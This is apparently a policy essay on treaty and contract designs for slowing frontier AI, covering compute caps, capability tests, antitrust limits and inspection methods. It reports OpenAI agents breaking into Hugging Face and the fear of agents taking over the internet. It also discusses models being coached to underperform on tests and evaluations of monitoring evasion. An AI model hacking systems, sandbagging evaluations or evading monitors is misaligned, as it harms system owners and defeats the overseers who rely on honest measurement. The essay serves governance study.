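In the 1960s, governments set up INTELSAT to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. In most countries a state post office ran the telephones, but in the United States private companies did, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to handle satellites. The governments therefore wrote two agreements. States joined the main treaty, which covered INTELSAT's aims and powers. Each state then either signed the Operating Agreement, which covered finance and running the satellites, or designated a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. Comsat signed for the United States. An interim version dated from 1964, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973.

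Comsat had rights, debts and votes of its own. Each signatory paid for the satellites roughly in proportion to its use of them and earned a return on its investment. Board votes were allocated by investment share, capped at 40% for any one member. The states met separately in an assembly, where each had one vote. Disputes went to arbitration. If a signatory failed to meet its obligations, the others could remove it, and its government then had to take its place, choose a replacement or leave the organisation.

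Firms joined willingly because INTELSAT was for years the only practical way to send calls and television across the oceans by satellite. It also became a protected monopoly. Members had to consult INTELSAT before using a rival system, partly to avoid doing it significant economic harm, and the United States did not decide to allow private competitors until 1984. In 2001 the members turned the satellite business into a private company and kept a small intergovernmental body to check that it kept serving poorer countries.

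### Mining contracts and vaccine contracts

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state owns the minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to explore for them needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state that has joined the convention. The company accepts the authority's control, reports its data and lets inspectors aboard its ships. The authority can fine the company, and can suspend or end the contract after serious and persistent violations. Either side can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international tribunal in Hamburg, where the company can appear as a party in its own right.

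The sponsoring state must pass laws and take administrative measures to make the company comply. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber held that a state that has done so is not liable if the company still causes damage. It also declined to set a lower standard for developing countries, because companies might then seek out lenient sponsors. The opinion followed a question from Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 inhabitants that wanted to sponsor a mining venture. An AI developer could also look for a small, friendly sponsor, which is another reason to make the parent company's home state responsible.

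The seabed mining system is weakest where a powerful state stays outside it. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold contracts with the International Seabed Authority, applied for permission to mine under a 1980 US law. An AI developer under contract with a treaty body could likewise seek permission from a state outside the treaty.

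The World Health Organization (WHO) requires manufacturers to sign a binding contract before they can get flu virus samples from its laboratory network. Governments agreed to this in 2011 in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which is not itself a treaty. The framework settled a dispute that began in 2007, when Indonesia started withholding samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the contract, a vaccine maker must make at least two promises from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its output during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices.

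No flu pandemic has tested these contracts, and a government might well block the promised exports. During the 2009 pandemic, Australia insisted that the vaccine maker CSL supply Australians first, which delayed an order for the United States.

In each of these systems, the international body had something the companies wanted, whether satellite capacity, mining rights or virus samples. An AI agency would start with nothing comparable. Developers would have little reason to sign unless the agency's member states gave it some control over chips, cloud computing or access to their markets.

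### The same design for six developers

An AI version of INTELSAT might start with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the American signatories of an operating agreement, and Alibaba and DeepSeek as the Chinese ones. In the main treaty, each state would promise that nobody under its jurisdiction would train above a compute threshold without first signing the operating agreement. The developers would promise an international agency to:

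- announce each large training run before starting it;
- give inspectors permanent desks and access to training records;
- stop a run when the agency orders it, and argue the case afterwards before a tribunal;
- deposit a large sum of money, which they would forfeit if the tribunal found a serious violation.

INTELSAT's rule of allotting votes in proportion to use would be a mistake here, because it would give most control to the developers with the most chips, whom the treaty is supposed to limit. States should set the threshold, and the companies could vote on technical matters such as how to count FLOP when a model learns from another model's output.

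The treaty would still need national laws, but a developer that had signed the contract could not complain that foreigners had imposed the rule on it. The developer could also challenge the agency directly, without persuading its government to take up the case. The agency could collect money abroad, because under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. The United States and China limit this to commercial disputes, so drafters would have to make sure that the contract counted as commercial.

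If Meta refused to sign, only the US government could stop it from training above the threshold. If the United States left the treaty, the American companies would lose their places too, as Comsat would have.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document describes four layers of controls:

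1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

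The wording commits the companies to much less than the list suggests. A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which makes binding security agreements with companies, examined it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove that a company has violated such a sentence. The companies used "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards. Near the end, they added that each is "committed to doing this" (Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*), which is firmer but has no date.

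The accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, as the National Law Review pointed out. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The board committee should make sure managers fix any problems, but the company doesn't have to hold a model back in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the accord more favorably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step".

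Ordinary law gives a company's pledge slightly more force than its wording suggests. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when a firm broke its own published privacy policy. A developer that advertised independent audits and never commissioned any would run a similar risk. Other governments could not bring such a case.

### Two earlier pledges

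| Pledge | Who signed | Main promise | What can happen to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep severe risks below its own limits | Criticism |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others; xAI for the chapter on safety and security only | To assess and reduce the gravest risks, involve outside evaluators and report serious incidents | Investigation and fines, if it has also breached the EU AI Act |

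The Seoul promise is the strongest of the three on paper, because a company that kept it would sometimes have to stop development. But each company sets its own limits and can change them. Nathan Calvin made this complaint about Anthropic in a list that the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He noted that in the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not offer enough assurance about the risks.

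The EU code is also voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign it. Signing gives a company one way to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later it signed the White House Accord. Meta may have preferred the accord's content, but it also seems relevant that only the EU code had a regulator behind it.

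### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei was among them, and on 12 September he went further and called for a slowdown.

His reasons, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave them, were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over much of the internet. He did not want to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly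 reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives "embedded evaluators" from an outside body, such as the testing group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
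3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

A company can take the first step alone by hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas a developer can ask its evaluators to leave unless a law or a contract with an international agency protects their place.

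At the second step, companies can share some safety research without help, but Amodei wrote that other forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is entirely up to governments. Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. Testing models before release under a global standards body would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with a deterrent.

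Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of it within hours. They agreed only loosely, because each supported his own variation and none gave up a particular model. Trump resisted because he did not want to lose ground to China. The accord the companies signed with him two weeks later included external auditors but no limit on pace.

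On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei called this and the company's other measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He also admitted that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

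### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

In the United States, companies that compete with each other risk breaking the law if they agree to build less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plain agreement to cut output, in which case a safety motive would probably not save it.

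In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that competitors could not defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Executives who join an illegal cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and private parties who prove harm can recover three times their losses.

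Other countries have such laws too. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back new technology. A slowdown that developers arranged among themselves would therefore need clearance in several jurisdictions.

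Antitrust risk depends on the form of cooperation. Holland & Knight contrasted companies that agree to slow down together with companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggested the statement as a model for warnings about dangerous AI behaviour. That model does not cover release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, which would be the subjects of a slowdown agreement.

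The companies' position on legal protection seems inconsistent. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies needed no waiver for the safety discussions they had been holding for several weeks. Both can be true if the talks avoided any agreement on pace.

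Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Even if the proposal became law, it would not protect companies that agreed to delay their next models, because it covers only information sharing.

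Officials were mostly unwilling to go further. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading firms were trying to keep rivals out. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and invited the developers to discuss specific concerns. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and favoured official guidance or letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. Guidance is quicker to issue and correct than an exemption, but it doesn't bind the courts, so private parties and state governments could still sue.

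A law that limited every developer would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Companies may lobby for such a law together, since the US Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid joint campaigns for legislation, even when the legislation would hurt a competitor. An operating agreement like INTELSAT's would still need an antitrust exemption, because it would be a contract among competitors about how fast to work. Congress would have to grant the exemption in the law implementing the treaty, and could limit it to terms that the governments had approved.

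### Whether pledges turn into law

The accord's signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters of pledges often expect this, and there are precedents for it. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents to neighbouring countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments used the guidelines as a basis for a binding convention, which they adopted that September.

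The Seoul pledge, which asked developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, has also influenced legislation. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Most of these companies had already promised to do this, which made the requirement easier for legislators to adopt.

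US federal experience is less encouraging. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and that October an executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because no statute had replaced the order.

According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators from both parties were discussing a duty of care in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Trump indicated that existing powers were adequate. A separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum safeguards and generally let states keep laws that protect people at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff's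 *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form any action would take, and suggested the states might move faster. The new majority lacks the votes to override a presidential veto.

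Pledges seem to become law when a legislature already wants to act, often after an accident, and needs a text that the industry has tried out. A pledge can also make legislation less likely, by giving a government that dislikes regulation an excuse not to act. The accord could have either effect. Before Congress could turn it into law, somebody would have to replace "should" with "must", decide who chooses the auditors, and specify what happens to a model that fails.

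### Who writes the rules

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that the leading companies want rules that suit them, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that only large, established companies could afford to comply, and that new ones would fail.

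The companies have been close to the drafting of federal rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) noted that it appeared in the same week as a White House order on AI and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government met the leading companies in August to discuss frontier models, and that smaller laboratories complained that Washington was keeping its rules private. According to thezvi, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, in which he argued for a federal law that would set a floor and leave states free to demand more.

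The motives are harder to judge. Albergotti (2025), who had spent years watching companies spin their interests as principles, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). But people who sincerely believe in a rule can still profit from it, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden.

A limit on the pace of the most capable models would mostly hold back the leaders and give the companies behind them time to catch up. The cartel charge is weak on that point, and a company that postpones its own training run is at least giving something up. Amodei would also apply the rules only to frontier companies and leave those companies open to ordinary lawsuits. The charge is stronger against expensive licences and audits, because a company with $10 billion in sales can easily afford them and a start-up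 approaching the frontier can't. Restrictions on publishing weights would protect companies that sell access to closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The auditors' financial independence is the other weakness. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The magazine also objected that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That link is indirect, and METR takes no money from AI companies. Accenture's contract is the more serious problem, because Accenture could lose a very large client if it reports too much bad news.

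A treaty could avoid this by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. Under a similar arrangement at the WHO, flu vaccine makers and other companies that use its laboratory network already pay about half of the network's running costs.

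## What would be limited and how compliance would be checked

An evaluator can check a company's compliance only if the rule is specific enough to measure against. Treaty drafters could limit an outcome (the creation of superintelligence), training compute, a model's tested abilities, research, chips, or the conduct of a class of companies. Their choice affects what a lawyer could prove and how a company could follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

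| What the treaty limits | What a lawyer could prove | How a company could stay formally within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Very little before somebody builds it | Insist that each new model falls short of the definition |
| Training compute | Roughly how many FLOP the company's chips could have performed | Stop just below the line and improve the model by methods that don't count |
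| Tested abilities | The model's score on a particular test | Coach the model to do badly, or test it without the tools it will later use |
| Research | What staff wrote, published and worked on | Describe the work as safety research or product design |
| Chips | How many listed chips the company holds, and where | Use chips just outside the definition, or rent them abroad |
| A class of company | The company's spending, from its accounts | Spread the spending over subsidiaries and partners |

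### Bans on an outcome or on research

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) and define it as anything that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, written by a corporate lawyer, objects that nobody could prove a violation until the disaster had happened, when there would be no court left to hear the case. The lawyer compares such a ban to tax law, which multinationals often avoid legally, and thinks they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. If companies avoided an AGI ban to that extent, it would be useless.

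The lawyer recommends strict liability for crossing precise thresholds well short of disaster, so that a company is responsible whether or not it meant any harm. The MIRI draft does much the same by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government that seriously feared extinction might not let clever legal arguments stop it from acting at home, but it would still need a precise rule to convince a rival government that a violation had taken place.

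Research is easier to define than superintelligence but harder to observe than a training run. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave an existing open model a similar ability for less than $450, which an inspector counting chips would not have noticed. Companies could also relabel forbidden capability research as safety research, because the two overlap. For example, OpenAI and others developed training on human ratings partly for safety, and the method later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

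A lawyer would have to rely on emails, notebooks and testimony. But experiments need chips, so limits on compute provide an indirect check on research.

### Training compute

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either of these 2025 models again would be illegal. They chose a low limit because setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

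Limiting compute has two advantages over the alternatives. Al Ramiah and Koopmanschap, with colleagues who include the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, argue that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can limit compute before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes their "Compute Pause Button" on this basis. A threshold also spares small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defended thresholds as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve close testing.

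Inspectors can estimate compute without access to the model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers get half of that in practice, 1,000 of the chips need about 23 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that had those chips for only a week could not have exceeded it.

Deciding which operations count is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several questions that a legal definition would have to answer:

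- A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, and the definition could include or exclude the compute this takes.
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, which could mean counting the same work twice.
- If a model keeps learning after release, every use of it could arguably count as training.
- A model above the threshold might discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold.

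Lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds when about 99% of training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers thought that later stages took 10–20%, mostly for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear definitions of compute to keep models just under the threshold. They also worry that American states will each define compute differently. A treaty would at least give all its parties one definition, though their courts might interpret it differently.

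### How a fixed cap drifts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assumed. At that rate, a developer under a compute cap set at the end of 2026 could, by the end of 2028, match a model that would have taken about 36 times (6 × 6) as much compute when the treaty began.

| Years after the cap takes effect | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth in year-zero compute, at sixfold a year | The same, at threefold a year | Cap needed to hold capability steady, at sixfold a year |
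|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

To stop this drift, the parties would have to cut the cap fast enough to bring it below 10²² FLOP in its third year, a level at which the MIRI draft doesn't require monitoring. The drift under a treaty would probably be slower, because developers made past gains with enormous budgets for experiments and no restrictions on research. But it could also be faster, since AI now does much of the research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

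New training figures from Anthropic are also evidence against a high threshold. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's legislature chose 10²⁶ in a 2024 bill to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, but the governor vetoed the bill. A treaty with that threshold would have left Anthropic free to build most of its 2026 models. The figures don't show that a cap of 10²⁴ would have the same weakness.

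Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute, would have required a very large cut. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin, because tests of ability are still imprecise. Even with that margin, the panel would only learn of a more efficient model after someone had built it.

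### Limits based on what a model can do

A treaty could also limit capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, drawing on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and researchers often report it in an equivalent form called loss.

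He also listed problems with the measure, summarised in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and as models approach it, small improvements in the score will represent large gains in ability. The measure also misses gains from the reasoning a model does before it answers.

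Kaplan showed how serious that last problem is. He set pretraining loss beside a score for general ability, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. IT之家 gave these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

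A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. OpenAI got most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 through reinforcement learning, which does not change pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that a cap on loss could push developers to rely on reinforcement learning even more. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit might make models more dangerous.

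A broad index of tests would catch o3, but each score in Epoch AI's index has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty had set the limit at 153, Google could reasonably have argued that nobody had proved a violation. Google would also have finished training the model by then.

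Kaplan would combine ability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors inside the company. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new model internally to build its successor. This combination is harder to game than a single score, but it would leave more room for legal disputes. It suits a regulator with discretion better than a treaty clause that two rival governments have to interpret the same way.

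### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers, whatever models they build. The rules would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. Their proposal is for American law, but the approach could also work in a treaty.

Proponents of a spending rule point out that o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, could outperform many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A spending rule would have covered it automatically, along with any model that OpenAI used only internally. The approach also suits risks that concern the company more than any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of a valuable training method.

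Spending is relatively easy to prove because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. A spending threshold is also a reasonable way to leave out universities and small companies. The largest developers spend so much that the threshold wouldn't have to be very precise to cover them.

A company could stay under a spending threshold by splitting itself up, or by having a cloud provider pay for its chips in return for shares. The treaty would therefore have to count the spending of the whole corporate group and value rented compute at market prices. Government laboratories publish no comparable accounts, and Chinese conglomerates such as Alibaba would have to separate their AI spending from that of their other businesses. An efficient developer such as Moonshot might spend too little to be covered.

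A spending rule determines which developers have duties, but doesn't limit what they may build. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its strictest duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty would do better to apply the company test and the compute test separately. Any company above the spending threshold would have to declare its work and admit inspectors, and the compute cap would apply to everyone.

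### Finding the chips and watching them

Checking a compute cap starts with finding the chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking down chips already sold by combining company reports, sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. These methods could still miss many smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

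New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip before it left, as in Belfield's proposed registry. The system would have to include Chinese factories as well as those in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Chinese government has worked hard to make its chip industry independent of other countries.

Companies would design chips to fall just outside the treaty's definition. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made a version called the H800, with slower connections between chips, that stayed just within the rules. DeepSeek trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s. The US tightened the rules in October 2023. A treaty would need a definition broad enough to cover future chips like the H800 without covering every games console.

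The MIRI draft lets people keep clusters equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer outside the monitoring system. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half speed, would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for two years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 40 days. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the compute cap and also makes compliance harder to check.

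Inspectors then need to know how companies use their declared chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the possible methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

Oversight relies on people who visit sites, read logs and question staff. An inspector's main job in a data centre would be to distinguish training from inference. Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can serve customers by itself. An inspector could therefore look for training by measuring traffic between groups of chips, without reading the data. Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable, because a developer uses much of the compute to have the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

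In a proof-based system, the developer shows by calculation that it trained the model as declared. Yonadav Shavit described one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen steps and check whether they got the same weights. Faking a convincing record afterwards would take a great deal of extra computing.

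Infrastructure-based methods build the limit into the equipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of FLOP until their owner gets a new licence, chips that run only approved models, and fixed groups of chips whose connections to the outside are fast enough to run a model for customers but too slow to train a large one. They concede that the hardware controls are not ready to use. Licensing also poses a political problem, because whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's data centres. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept licences from a company in the other country.

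Governments have often learned about secret programmes from people who worked in them. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that Biopreparat's biological weapons work was much larger than Western intelligence had thought. AI developers employ many people who might disclose secret work, and staff move between rival companies. Inspectors could interview employees separately and compare their accounts with the computer logs. This would work less well in China, where an employee who talked to foreign inspectors could go to prison, and the MIRI draft's offer of asylum would not protect relatives who stayed behind.

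### Inspecting a private company with secrets

Unlike a chemical factory, an AI model could be stolen by a dishonest inspector, who could copy its weights in hours. The weights are often the most valuable thing the company owns. The servers may also hold customers' private data, and the staff may know training methods that would save a competitor years. Scher and colleagues list leaks from verification among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. A full halt would reduce the commercial damage, because a rival could not use a stolen training method on a larger model. The method would be worth much more under a treaty that only slowed development.

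Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. METR had deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research there, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Some of this was probably valuable to competitors, but outsiders can't tell how much. A treaty could give the full report to the inspection agency and let the company propose redactions only for the published version.

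Uranium enrichment companies such as the European firm Urenco kept their centrifuge designs secret, but the International Atomic Energy Agency needed to check that they weren't making weapons-grade uranium. In 1983 six countries, the agency and Euratom agreed to short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors could take measurements and look for suspicious changes in the pipework, but they could not see inside the centrifuges. An AI inspector could similarly check cables, power use and the volume of data traffic without opening the developer's files.

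Some checks would require access to the files themselves. For these, the inspected company could supply the computer, let the inspectors run agreed software on it, and allow them to take away only a yes or no answer, such as whether the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a comparable device for nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002. It would have confirmed an object's main features without displaying secret measurements. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use. Each side has to trust that the device hasn't been rigged, which is hard to guarantee when one of them built it.

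The treaty also has to specify who pays for a leak. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that a company could claim compensation if the government disclosed secrets it had promised to keep confidential. An American developer whose method leaked through a treaty inspection would probably sue its own government, and the damages could be very large. The US would therefore want the agency to insure its inspectors, and would probably insist on the right to reject individual inspectors.

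### Whether anyone could verify China's promises

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science and technology advisory council, told Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown. He argued that the Soviet comparison was wrong because, with any Chinese promise on AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also told CBS that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused, as reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

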